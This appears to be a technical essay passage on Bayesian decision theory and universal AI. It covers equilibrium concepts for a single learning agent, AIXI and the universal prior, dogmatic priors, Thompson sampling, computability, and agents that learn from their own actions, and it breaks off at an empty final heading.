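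The agent's belief starts at the prior of 0.05, and its own choices do not change it. A payout of 1 from the untried lever raises the belief to 1 and a payout of 0 lowers it to 0, as Bayes' rule requires. Nature gets its full payoff only by paying out as its type specifies. The agent's policy is best after every history. Before any trial, staying with the known lever has an expected total of 5, compared with 4.775 for trying the other. If the agent pulls the untried lever by accident, its policy is to stay there after a payout of 1 and go back after a payout of 0. If the lever pays 1 and later 0, the history is impossible under either type. The agent may then adopt any belief, and the same threshold determines the best choice given that belief.

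With this prior, trying the lever is strictly worse, so the agent never tries it in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Unlike the employer in the hiring game, the agent can't hold just any belief about the choice that never occurs.

The policy is *ex post* optimal if the untried lever is bad, but not if it is good, because always pulling that lever would then earn 10, twice what the policy earns. By the agent's own estimate, knowing in advance whether the lever is good would raise its average earnings by only 0.25, to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.25.

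### Subjective games

Economists had studied equilibria of this kind two decades before Li's manuscript. In *Subjective games and equilibria*, Kalai and Lehrer (1995) object that Nash and Bayesian equilibrium require players to have objective knowledge of the game and of their opponents' strategies, which they often lack. In a subjective game, each player instead forms its own assessment of how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and chooses a best response to that assessment. For a single agent, the assessment is an environment measure, such as the mixture $\xi$.

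Kalai and Lehrer (1991), in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, define the equilibrium for players who discount the future. A strategy is subjectively rational if it is a best response to the player's own beliefs about the others' strategies. The strategies form a subjective equilibrium if the play they produce has the same probabilities as the play each player expects. Any further updating can then only reinforce the beliefs. For one agent with policy $\pi$ in a true environment $\mu$, the two conditions become

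$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}\ge V^{\pi'}_{\xi}\ \text{ for every policy }\pi',\qquad P^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\ \text{ for every history }h$$

The second condition has the same $\pi$ on both sides, so it compares $\xi$ with the truth only along histories that the agent's own policy can produce. At a belief of 0.05, a policy of never trying the lever meets both conditions, even if the lever is good.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium need not meet the second condition at the start. On slot machine A, with a prior of one half, the agent expects L to pay with probability 0.55, but the true probability is 0.8. Kalai and Lehrer show that players in a repeated game who keep optimising against their own assessments converge to a subjective equilibrium.

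For a single agent whose prior gives the true environment positive weight, this follows from the error bound. However, the bound counts only errors about percepts that the agent actually receives. It places no limit on how wrong the agent can be about a lever it doesn't pull. (With several learners, convergence is a harder matter, because each one's learning changes what the others have to predict.)

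Kalai and Lehrer's examples include a single player facing a bandit with several arms, bandits with several players, and repeated competition between firms that choose how much to produce. With the untried lever, play converges immediately. The agent is in a subjective equilibrium from the first round, even though it has learned nothing about the second lever.

More reassuringly, Kalai and Lehrer also prove that if the players of a repeated game observe one another's actions perfectly, their behaviour in a subjective equilibrium is close to behaviour in a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose one of two firms keeps its price high because it wrongly believes that the other would answer a cut with a price war. There may then be a Nash equilibrium with the same prices in which the other firm really would start a price war, so someone who saw only the prices could not tell the two situations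 apart.

The lever example has a counterpart to this. Never trying the lever is a best reply to a bad lever, so the two form a Nash equilibrium in the version of $\Gamma_1$ where nature picks its program freely. An agent that never tries the lever gets the same percepts whether the lever is good or bad. But if the lever is good, the agent still loses 5, even though its behaviour matches the equilibrium with the bad lever.

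### Self-confirming equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define a closely related concept in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play but can be wrong about situations that never arise. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) explain that the concept is meant for settings where players see how the game ended each time they play it, and where their beliefs only have to match how often each ending occurs. They note that players may also use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict moves they have never seen, which the concept ignores. This limitation hardly matters for a lever, because it has no goals from which anyone could deduce its payout.

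Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, give the version for one decision maker. An action $a^*$ and a belief $w$ are a self-confirming equilibrium in the true environment if

- $a^*$ has the highest expected payoff for a single round under $w$, and
- $w$ gives probability 1 to candidates that predict the same observations after $a^*$ as the true environment does.

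The first condition covers only a single round, so it leaves out the value of information. Choosing the known lever satisfies it at any belief up to 0.5, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a belief of 0.3 would try the other lever immediately. Kalai and Lehrer's condition applies to the strategy for the whole repeated game, so it includes the value of information.

| Does never trying a good lever qualify? | Belief 0.05 | Belief 0.3 |
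|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | yes | no |
| Subjective equilibrium of the whole game | yes | no |
| Self-confirming equilibrium of one round | yes | yes |
| *Ex post* optimal | no | no |

Battigalli and Lanzani connect the one-round definition with long-run learning. If the true environment has positive prior weight and the agent has a unique optimal strategy for the repeated problem, its belief converges with probability 1. If, in addition, one action is uniquely best for a single round under the limit belief, the actions and beliefs converge to a self-confirming equilibrium.

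The proof first shows that the agent's beliefs converge, because they lie between 0 and 1 and the expected value of each updated belief is the current belief. If the agent takes an action infinitely often, the remaining candidates must agree about its results in the limit, since disagreement would keep moving the belief. The action then teaches the agent nothing, so the agent keeps taking it only because it gives the highest expected immediate reward.

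The theorem guarantees that the agent eventually settles on an action, but not that this action is the best one. In Battigalli and Lanzani's example, a safe action always pays 2 and a risky one pays 3 or 0. The agent knows that the chance of a 3 is either 1/2 or 5/6, so the risky action is worth either 1.5 or 2.5 on average. The agent takes the risky action until the probability it assigns to the worse case exceeds a threshold, which is higher for more patient agents. Once it switches to the safe action, it learns nothing more, so it never switches back. If the risky action is worse, the agent will end up with the safe one, though it never becomes certain that this is right. If the risky action is better, the agent may keep taking it and learn the truth, or an early run of zeros may make it switch to the safe action permanently.

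This can happen quickly. Suppose an agent cares only about the current round, so its threshold is 0.5, and initially assigns probability 0.4 to the worse case. A zero triples the odds of the worse case, and a 3 multiplies them by 3/5. The agent gives up after a zero on the first try, or after a 3 followed by a zero. If the risky action is actually better, the chance of one of these sequences is 1/6 + 5/36, or about 31 percent. Unlike the agent with the untried lever, which was pessimistic from the start, this agent initially thought the better case more likely and still ended up with the wrong action.

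All of these definitions include the true environment among the candidates. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) drops that assumption. It separates the objective game from each player's subjective model, which may exclude the true environment. Players best-respond to the candidates that come closest to the data their own actions produce. For example, suppose a lever pays 1 on 80 percent of pulls, but the agent considers only 60 and 30 percent possible. With enough pulls, it settles on 60 percent. That beats the known lever, so the agent keeps pulling and forever underestimates its chance of winning, even though it observes the outcome of every pull.

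### Whose lottery is it?

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires "correct" initial beliefs, meaning beliefs that match the odds of the opening lottery, so it seems to exclude the false belief.

Suppose a factory ships boxes with these two levers, and the untried lever is good in 5 percent of them. If 100 agents with one box each never try the lever, they earn 500 in total. If they all tried it once, about 5 would earn 10 and 95 would earn 4.5, or 477.5 in total. A belief of 0.05 is correct in the textbook sense because it matches the share of good boxes, and never trying is the better policy for the group, even though the five agents with good boxes would earn more by trying.

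Now suppose the lever is good in 60 percent of the boxes, and the agents still believe it is good in 5 percent. They still earn 500, but trying the lever would have earned them 780. With the same boxes, beliefs and behaviour, whether the agents are in equilibrium depends on which rate the theorist writes into the game as the prior. They are in equilibrium if the prior is their own 5 percent, but not if it is the factory's 60 percent, because their initial belief is then incorrect.

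For an agent in an unknown environment, there is usually no factory whose rate the prior could match. The condition then requires only that the agent's belief equal itself, so any belief satisfies it by definition, including 0.05.

Harsanyi's lottery was controversial for a related reason. His method assumes that the possible types and their distribution are common knowledge. According to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), this idea met resistance at the time but later became a firm part of game theory. The paper studies agents that do not know the distribution.

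When chance redraws the types every round, players who observe enough can learn the distribution. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) show in *Learning to play Bayesian games* that if players observe both the actions and nature's move after each round, the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria with a common prior, so lasting disagreement about nature has no effect on play. If they observe less, wrong beliefs can survive. In our example, a box that displayed what every lever would have paid, pulled or not, would end the agent's false belief after one round.

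One of their examples is a bandit in which assumptions about nature take the place of an experiment. A player is brave or timid, and nature chooses L or R. Each round, chance draws one of the four combinations with equal probability. Staying out gives a payoff of 0. Going in gives a brave player 1 under L and 2 under R, and a timid player 2 under L and −1 under R. The player sees its own payoff but not nature's move.

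When the player is brave, it always goes in and learns from its payoffs that L and R are equally frequent. If it assumes that nature's move is independent of its own type, it concludes that going in when timid is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it goes in then too. If it believes that nature always plays R when the player is timid, it stays out when timid and never sees the payoffs that would correct this belief. Osborne and Rubinstein's independent priors would exclude that belief, but they can't help the agent with the levers, because it has no braver type to learn from.

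Dekel and colleagues also raise a problem for treating nature as a player. Suppose players in a Nash equilibrium disagree about nature's probabilities, and nature is replaced with a player who doesn't care about the outcome and moves exactly as nature did. The result is generally no longer a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium players know one another's strategies. In the factory with 60 percent good levers, an indifferent player who chose the boxes at that rate would have the strategy "good with probability 0.6". The agents would have to know this strategy, so they would try the lever. In Li's game the false belief survives because chance chooses the type, and nature, the player, only emits percepts according to it. The agent is right about what each type would do by definition, since a type is a rule for emitting percepts.

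### What the word "equilibrium" still claims

After these subtractions, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium between one agent and its environment still guarantees that the agent updates its beliefs soundly and follows a policy that is best according to those beliefs. As long as the agent trusts its prior, it will never see a reason to change that policy. These guarantees don't involve comparing the agent's beliefs or policy with the true environment.

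Economists often use "equilibrium" in a stronger sense. Dekel and colleagues assume that equilibrium arises from learning, so an equilibrium belief is one that has survived a long series of observations. Our agent's belief of 0.05 has also survived every observation, but none of them could have counted against it. For complex environments, *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (1992), a survey of Bayesian learning, concludes only that the learner expects its beliefs to converge somewhere, with probability one under its own prior. Our agent's belief has already converged, since it has stayed at its initial value.

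A defender of Bayes-optimality can answer that it was never meant to guarantee more. Anyone who says the agent should have tried the lever is relying on information the agent doesn't have. At a belief of 0.05, trying the lever has an expected loss of 0.225, so the agent would be acting against its own judgement if it tried it. If the belief is unreasonable, the fault lies in the prior, which Bayes-optimality takes as given. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* argues more broadly that a subjective view of probability clarifies the difference between advising a player and describing how players behave, a difference that the search for solution concepts often obscures. "Don't try" is hard to fault as advice to someone who holds the belief.

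A case where the agent isn't badly informed supports this answer. If the agent has 100 untried levers, each independently good with probability 0.05, it is 99.4 percent sure that at least one of them pays double, but it still never tries any. When only one untried lever is left, trying it is worth 4.775, as before. When two are left, a failed trial of one leads back to a situation in which the known lever is best, so that trial is also worth 4.775, and the same argument covers any number. The agent is too impatient to look for a better lever, since finding one would take about 20 pulls on average, and by then a reward counts for only 12 percent of its present value.

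Still, under this defence, optimality gives no reason to prefer an agent with a belief of 0.2 to one with 0.05, although the first would earn 10 from a good lever and the second earns 5. Other standards do separate them. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent would try the lever at any belief and lose 0.5 if it is bad. An agent that minimised its worst-case regret would try it at once with probability 10/11, which limits its expected regret to 0.45 whether the lever is good or bad, against 5 for the agent that never tries a good lever. Both agents would do worse than the Bayesian agent on the factory's boxes if only 5 percent of them were good. A designer who wants to keep the Bayesian agent has to choose the prior with the threshold in mind, since a bad enough prior can trap even a universal agent in this way.

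## The game with every computable environment: AIXI as an equilibrium

The agent with the untried lever considered only two environments. An agent meant to cope with any environment needs a much larger class, and Li ends with a game in which Nature's types are all the environments that some program can simulate. The agent's best reply is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 as an ideal general-purpose agent.

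### Environments as programs

No algorithm can list exactly the computable environment measures. Some programs emit a few percepts and then run forever without emitting another. As Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no algorithm can separate these programs from the rest, so the class of environments has to include them.

Its members are the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. "Chronological" has its earlier meaning, that later actions never affect earlier percepts. A semimeasure is like a measure, except that its probabilities may add up to less than they should:

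$$\sum_{x_n\in\mathcal{X}}\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})\le\nu(x_{<n}\mid a_{<n})$$

If $\nu$ gives "lamp on" probability 0.5 and "lamp off" probability 0.3, the missing 0.2 is the probability that no percept comes. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to $\nu$'s probabilities, though it may never be able to compute how close the bounds are.

Each member has a program, so there are only countably many, and all of them can have positive weight. The universal prior gives more weight to simpler environments:

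$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

$K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program). An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has weight 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights below 1. Dividing every weight by this sum makes them add up to 1, as a prior must, and doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

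Suppose a lever has paid on each of its first 20 pulls. If the program for "always pays" takes 10 bits and the one for "pays 20 times, then never again" takes 25, the agent considers the first $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times as likely as the second, although both fit the data.

AIXI is the agent AIξ for this class and this prior. It follows a policy that is optimal in the universal mixture:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}\in\arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{\xi_U}(h),\qquad \xi_U(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

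The $U$ stands for the universal machine that defines $K$.

With this mixture, Bayes' rule gives a posterior after every finite history. Some program ignores the actions and prints exactly the percepts in that history, so $\xi_U$ gives the history positive probability. In the lamp box with four candidates, an R button that worked once and then failed contradicted every candidate. AIXI would shift its belief to longer programs, such as "R works on odd presses". The prior therefore determines the agent's beliefs even after a surprise, and in equilibrium it also determines the agent's action after every finite history, except when actions tie.

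### What to do with the missing probability

A type that may fall silent is not quite a strategy for nature, because the probabilities of a strategy have to add up to 1. One way to fix this is to add "the end" as an extra percept, after which the agent receives nothing. Another is to normalise, which means rescaling the probabilities after each action:

$$\nu'(x\mid ha)=\frac{\nu(x\mid ha)}{\sum_{x'}\nu(x'\mid ha)}$$

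Li gives this formula, which is due to Ray Solomonoff, the founder of the theory. Li also gives an alternative that assigns all the missing probability to one chosen percept.

Normalising can change what the agent does. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk of ending the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. Normalising removes the risk of ending, which raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 2.

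Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting missing probability as a chance of death, and of no canonical way to redistribute it. They also consider interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. If the lowest possible reward is zero, an agent that assumes the worst about what comes next gets the same values as if the interaction had ended. If rewards can be negative, the two interpretations give different values, because death brings zero reward and so becomes attractive. They cite earlier work in which such agents become suicidal.

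### Three descriptions of intelligence

Li describes intelligence in three ways and treats them as equivalent:

- as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the game against all these semimeasures, only if the agent's belief is the universal prior;
- as an *ex post* equilibrium of the same game, only if the agent pretends that the universal mixture is the true environment;
- as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the game against deterministic programs, only if the agent's belief is the Solomonoff prior.

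The first two coincide by the mixture theorem from $\Gamma_2$. The third returns to $\Gamma_1$. The Solomonoff prior gives each deterministic program $q$ of length $|q|$ the weight $2^{-|q|}$, the probability of producing $q$ by tossing a coin for each bit. The universal machine can keep reading coin tosses as it runs, so this prior also covers random environments. For example, a short program followed by endless random bits represents a slot machine.

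Adding up the weights of the programs that fit a history gives a mixture $M$, but Li's theorem guarantees only that $M$ and $\xi_U$ agree up to a constant factor. Two agents whose mixtures agree this closely can still act differently. If one mixture gives levers L and R winning probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.45, all their probabilities agree within a factor of 2, yet an agent using the first would choose L and an agent using the second would choose R. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the two constructions are equivalent but not necessarily equal. $M$ is also a mixture of semimeasures, with slightly different weights, so the third description fits an AIXI, though perhaps not the same one.

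The words "only if" are harder to defend. The agent at the slot machine was in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with a prior of one half on each of two machines. In the larger class, too, any prior with positive weights has a best policy and forms an equilibrium with it. If Li means that only the universal prior makes the equilibrium agent *intelligent*, that claim needs an argument beyond the equilibrium conditions.

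李 argues for a preference for simplicity in the 2020 article. If a prior spreads its weight too evenly over the hypotheses, no learning method does better on average than any other, as happened with the 64 equally weighted programs for the lamp box. A preference for simplicity makes learning possible by breaking this evenness. But 李 lists two other priors that also break it. One favours worlds that combine varied phenomena with simple laws, and the other comes from the prediction game against a hostile God. The argument therefore shows that the agent needs some bias, but not which one. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes more generally that a prior expresses inductive assumptions, which nobody can justify in an absolute sense, so in that sense no prior is universal.

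### What AIXI learns to predict

The usual defence of the universal prior is that, for prediction, its details hardly matter. The mixture never gives a string of percepts less than $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that the true environment $\mu$ gives it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this property domination. It limits the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities to $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The expected value of that logarithm is the sum of the relative entropies of all the cycles, and each cycle's squared error is at most its relative entropy. Li's error bound from $\Gamma_2$ therefore becomes, up to an additive constant,

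$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{x}\big(\mu(x\mid h_{k-1}a_k)-\xi_U(x\mid h_{k-1}a_k)\big)^2\Big]\le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693. The squared error in a single cycle can be as large as 2, so AIXI could predict badly for hundreds of cycles. But over a million cycles, the average squared error is below 0.0007.

A complicated environment may also be easier to predict than its length suggests. Li's theorem lets any candidate $\rho$ stand in for $\mu$ if the relative entropy between them is added to the limit. If the total relative entropy between the 1,000-bit environment and a 50-bit one is 10, the limit falls from 693 to about 45.

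Changing the universal machine has little effect on the bound. If the new machine needs a 200-bit translator to run the old one's programs, $K(\mu)$ rises by at most 200 bits and the bound by at most 139, however long the interaction lasts. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field therefore tend to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

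As with the untried lever, the bound covers only the actions the agent takes, because each term concerns the percept that follows $a_k$, the action chosen in that cycle. Leike and Hutter write that AIXI comes to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take, so it approaches a subjective equilibrium.

### A prior that enforces a policy

Leike and Hutter show that the machine matters a great deal for what AIXI does. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. They build an environment $\nu_\pi$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it pays 0 forever. Then they mix it with the old mixture:

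$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi_U$$

Every environment in the class keeps a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is still a universal mixture, and some universal machine generates it. The prior behind it is called dogmatic.

Let $\varepsilon=0.01$ and measure value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest reward in every cycle. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions, so its belief in $\nu_\pi$ stays at 99 percent. Deviating has value 0 if $\nu_\pi$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects a value of at least 0.01 from doing so.

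This is the untried lever again, with the threat of permanent punishment added, but this agent gives positive weight to every computable environment, including those in which deviating would earn more reward. Each of those environments has 1/200 of its former weight, which raises the prediction bound by only $\ln 200$, or 5.3. For a 1,000-bit environment, the bound rises from 693 to 698, yet the agent may do almost anything.

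In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. The policy might get only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this policy, even though random guessing would be right half the time. The threat of a future without reward fails only when the agent cares about nothing beyond the current cycle.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the uniquely best one under some universal prior. A different universal prior makes all policies equally good. Before the interaction starts, the machine that defines this prior reads one random bit for each cycle of the agent's life, and each bit decides whether the two actions swap their effects in that cycle. From the agent's perspective, both actions then have the same probability of leading to any given result.

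So even if we grant Li the universal prior, perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes hardly any policy until we specify which universal machine defines that prior. Plain Nash equilibrium excluded just as few policies in the lamp box example.

The machines that produce this behavior seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. Another option is to require short translators to and from a reference machine, but that leaves open which reference machine is natural. The requirement may not exclude much either, because a dogmatic machine for $\varepsilon=0.01$ can run the ordinary machine's programs with 7 extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is also short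 if the policy is simple.

Averaging over machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines and finds that, if this prior includes all the universal machines, the resulting mixture belongs to the same class of priors as before. The paper infers that no class of machines with good properties for induction can allow arbitrary weights on its members.

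### When every policy is Pareto optimal

Like Hutter, Li proves that the equilibrium policy is Pareto optimal, so no other policy dominates it. On the slot machine, this rules out some policies. Pulling L first, then switching after a win and staying after a loss, earns 1.28 on machine A and 0.69 on machine B. Pulling L first, then staying after a win and switching after a loss, earns 1.52 and 0.81, so the first policy is not Pareto optimal.

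It becomes Pareto optimal once the class includes a machine on which L pays on the first pull and only R pays on the second. Leike and Hutter use this idea to prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy seems to dominate $\pi$, they find a history that both policies could produce and after which the two act differently. A simple program can replay the percepts of that history and then pay 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ does, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, so it doesn't dominate $\pi$. Li's theorem therefore holds for an agent that never does anything as well as for AIXI.

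Another way to rank policies is by their average value under the universal prior. Li presents the *ex interim* value as such a measure of intelligence, following a proposal by Hutter and Shane Legg. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as the upper bound on that measure. This is true by definition if the agent and the measure use the same prior, but with different priors the ranking can reverse. Leike and Hutter construct a measure that puts almost all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores close to 0, while other policies can score close to 1. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

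A Bayesian can accept that conclusion, since the best policy for one prior need not be the best for another. But the conclusion rules out citing AIXI's optimality as a reason to trust its prior.

### Learning by sampling

Other replies give up some Bayes-optimality to get a guarantee that holds for every prior. The usual guarantee is asymptotic optimality, which requires the difference between the agent's value and the best possible value, both counted from the present cycle on, to shrink to zero:

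$$V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)\to 0\quad\text{for every }\mu\text{ in the class}$$

AIXI does not achieve this in general. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a stronger result by Lattimore and Hutter that, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, no deterministic policy can guarantee that it will eventually stay within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. According to Leike and Hutter, the Bayesian agent does become optimal if the environments are restricted to Markov decision processes where it can always return to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead.

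In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues study a Thompson sampling agent, which draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. It draws again once the steps taken since the last draw account for most of the discount weight that remained when it drew. They prove that in any countable class containing the true environment, the expected difference between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero over time.

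The proof relies on the agent continuing to explore. The weight of the true environment $\mu$ doesn't fade to zero, so the agent keeps some chance of drawing $\mu$ and following its best policy. The same holds for any other environment $\rho$ that keeps its weight. The agent therefore tries both policies often enough to reveal any lasting difference between the predictions of $\mu$ and $\rho$, and their predictions for both policies end up close. The best policy for $\rho$ is at least as good in $\rho$ as the best policy for $\mu$, so it must be nearly as good in $\mu$.

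This agent will eventually pull the untried lever. At a belief of 0.05, it draws the good case once in 20 draws on average, and the belief stays at 0.05 until it does. Each draw sets the policy for a block of 29 rounds, enough to cover 95 percent of the future's weight at a discount factor of 0.9, so the first trial comes after about 550 rounds on average. (The actual algorithm lengthens these blocks over time, so the wait would be longer.) If the lever is good, the agent earns the maximum from then on, but rewards that distant are worth practically nothing when discounted to the first round. If the lever is bad, the agent still follows the policy for the good case and keeps pulling it for the whole block, losing 4.76 instead of the 0.5 it would lose in a single trial.

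The agent should not have tried the lever, given its own beliefs. Thompson sampling is therefore not sequentially rational, and it isn't part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Li's game.

A dogmatic prior doesn't constrain this agent forever either. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one draw in a hundred comes from the old mixture instead of the threatening environment, so the agent eventually deviates. If no punishment follows, it drops its belief in $\nu_\pi$. If the threat is real, it loses all future reward. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives no incentive to avoid such traps, since inside a trap every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore traps, in case they contain something valuable. For total reward, their proof that the average loss per cycle vanishes requires that the environment allow recovery from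 mistakes and that the discounting meet some further conditions.

Exploration also loses a lot of reward when there are many options. In one of their examples, a known lever gives a reward slightly below 1, one of $n$ unknown levers gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 100 unknown levers and a known one that gives 0.99, the Bayesian agent stays with the known lever and over 100 rounds earns 1 less in total than always pulling the best lever would, while Thompson sampling earns about 50 less.

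Exploration may also never stop. Leike and colleagues describe environments in which a better path may open at some unknown time, so the agent must keep checking for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, each fruitless check puts the agent 0.045 below the optimum. The checks become rarer but never end, so the expected gap tends to zero but the gap itself does not.

Adding exploration remains the standard remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names Thompson sampling as one way to repair AIXI. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* predicts the total reward that would follow each action, without modeling its environment. It takes a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction.

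### How much of this a computer could do

No program computes AIXI. A computer can approximate $\xi_U$ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't determine how much probability is left to add. Choosing an action is even harder. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that, for AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, no program can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on the right action, even if we don't require a way to tell when it has settled.

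The program would have to recognise exact ties between actions, but finer approximation can't confirm that two values are equal. Hutter's original formula also counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, which a program can't check in finite time. Both obstacles disappear if the agent counts rewards cycle by cycle, including those received before the percepts stop, and accepts any action within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best. For this version, there is a program whose guesses are eventually correct.

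Exploration doesn't make the problem harder in this sense. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) constructs an exploring agent that a program can approximate in the same way. In every computable environment, the agent's shortfall from the optimum, averaged over time, goes to zero. These results don't make AIXI practical. According to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains on the intelligence measure.

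## When the agent's own action is evidence about the environment

In all the games so far, the agent learns from percepts and never from its own choices, because chance draws nature's type independently of what the agent is like. That independence is a reasonable assumption for a slot machine, but less so for an environment that contains a copy of the agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent plays one round against a program that probably runs the same code, and expects it to make the same choice with probability 0.9. If the agent counts its own choice as evidence, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting. Cooperating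 is better whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

If types are independent, the agent can't make this calculation. It must assign the same probability $q$ to the other player cooperating, whichever option it chooses. Cooperating is then worth $3q$ and defecting $1+4q$, so defecting is better by $1+q$ for every $q$.

### Two ways for a percept to depend on an action

The other player's move can go together with the agent's for two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

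In the first case, the environment responds to the agent's action. For example, a copying environment gives probability 0.9 to the percept that matches the agent's latest move. $\Gamma_2$ allows this because $\nu(x\mid ha)$ can depend on $a$ in any way. Neither the update formula nor perfect Bayesian equilibrium needs to change. Only the percept changes the agent's belief, but over several rounds the agent can test for such an environment by trying both moves. If the agent is certain it faces the copying environment, its equilibrium policy for a single round is to cooperate.

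The second reason is that the action changes how likely the candidates are, although none of them responds to it. This requires candidates that also predict the agent's actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such a candidate a universe. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability $\lambda(a\mid h)$ of the agent's next action as well as the probability $\lambda(x\mid ha)$ of the next percept. The belief now moves twice in each cycle, and the first move comes before any percept:

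$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)\,w(\lambda\mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'}\lambda'(a\mid h)\,w(\lambda'\mid h)}$$

One of the paper's examples carries over to the dilemma. Two universes are equally likely. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in the friendly universe and 0.1 in the hostile one. In both, the players move independently, so neither's move affects the other's. If the agent cooperates, its belief in the friendly universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, this probability is 0.18. Cooperating is then worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. If the agent's own move did not change its belief, cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

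In $\Gamma_2$, this first step violates the condition of action-determined beliefs, so an agent that updates this way is not part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as Osborne and Rubinstein define it.

An agent can learn something from its own action only if it is uncertain which policy it is running. Correlation between the agent's type and nature's, which Harsanyi's lottery allows, isn't enough. One can define an equilibrium for that case by making the agent's belief about nature depend on its own type. But the agent knows its type before it moves, so it has already drawn every conclusion about nature that its type supports. It therefore compares cooperating and defecting under the same belief, and it defects.

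An agent that conditions on its own actions also can't work out what it would believe after an action it gives zero probability, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. For example, an agent that is certain it will cooperate can't work out what it would believe after defecting. This problem doesn't arise in $\Gamma_2$, where an agent that always started with L could still work out what it would believe after starting with R. To avoid the problem, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assumes a "grain of uncertainty", where the agent's mixture gives every history and every next action a positive probability.

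The agent can still be represented formally in $\Gamma_2$. Let $\rho$ be the weighted average of the universes, and define a single environment by $\nu_\rho(x\mid ha)=\rho(x\mid ha)$. In the example, this environment matches the agent's move with probability 0.82. An agent certain that it faces $\nu_\rho$ makes the same choices as the agent with two universes, and its policy is part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a game where nature has one type. But this agent thinks its move influences the other player's, and it has no uncertainty about which environment it faces, which methods such as Thompson sampling need.

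### Should an agent learn from its own choices?

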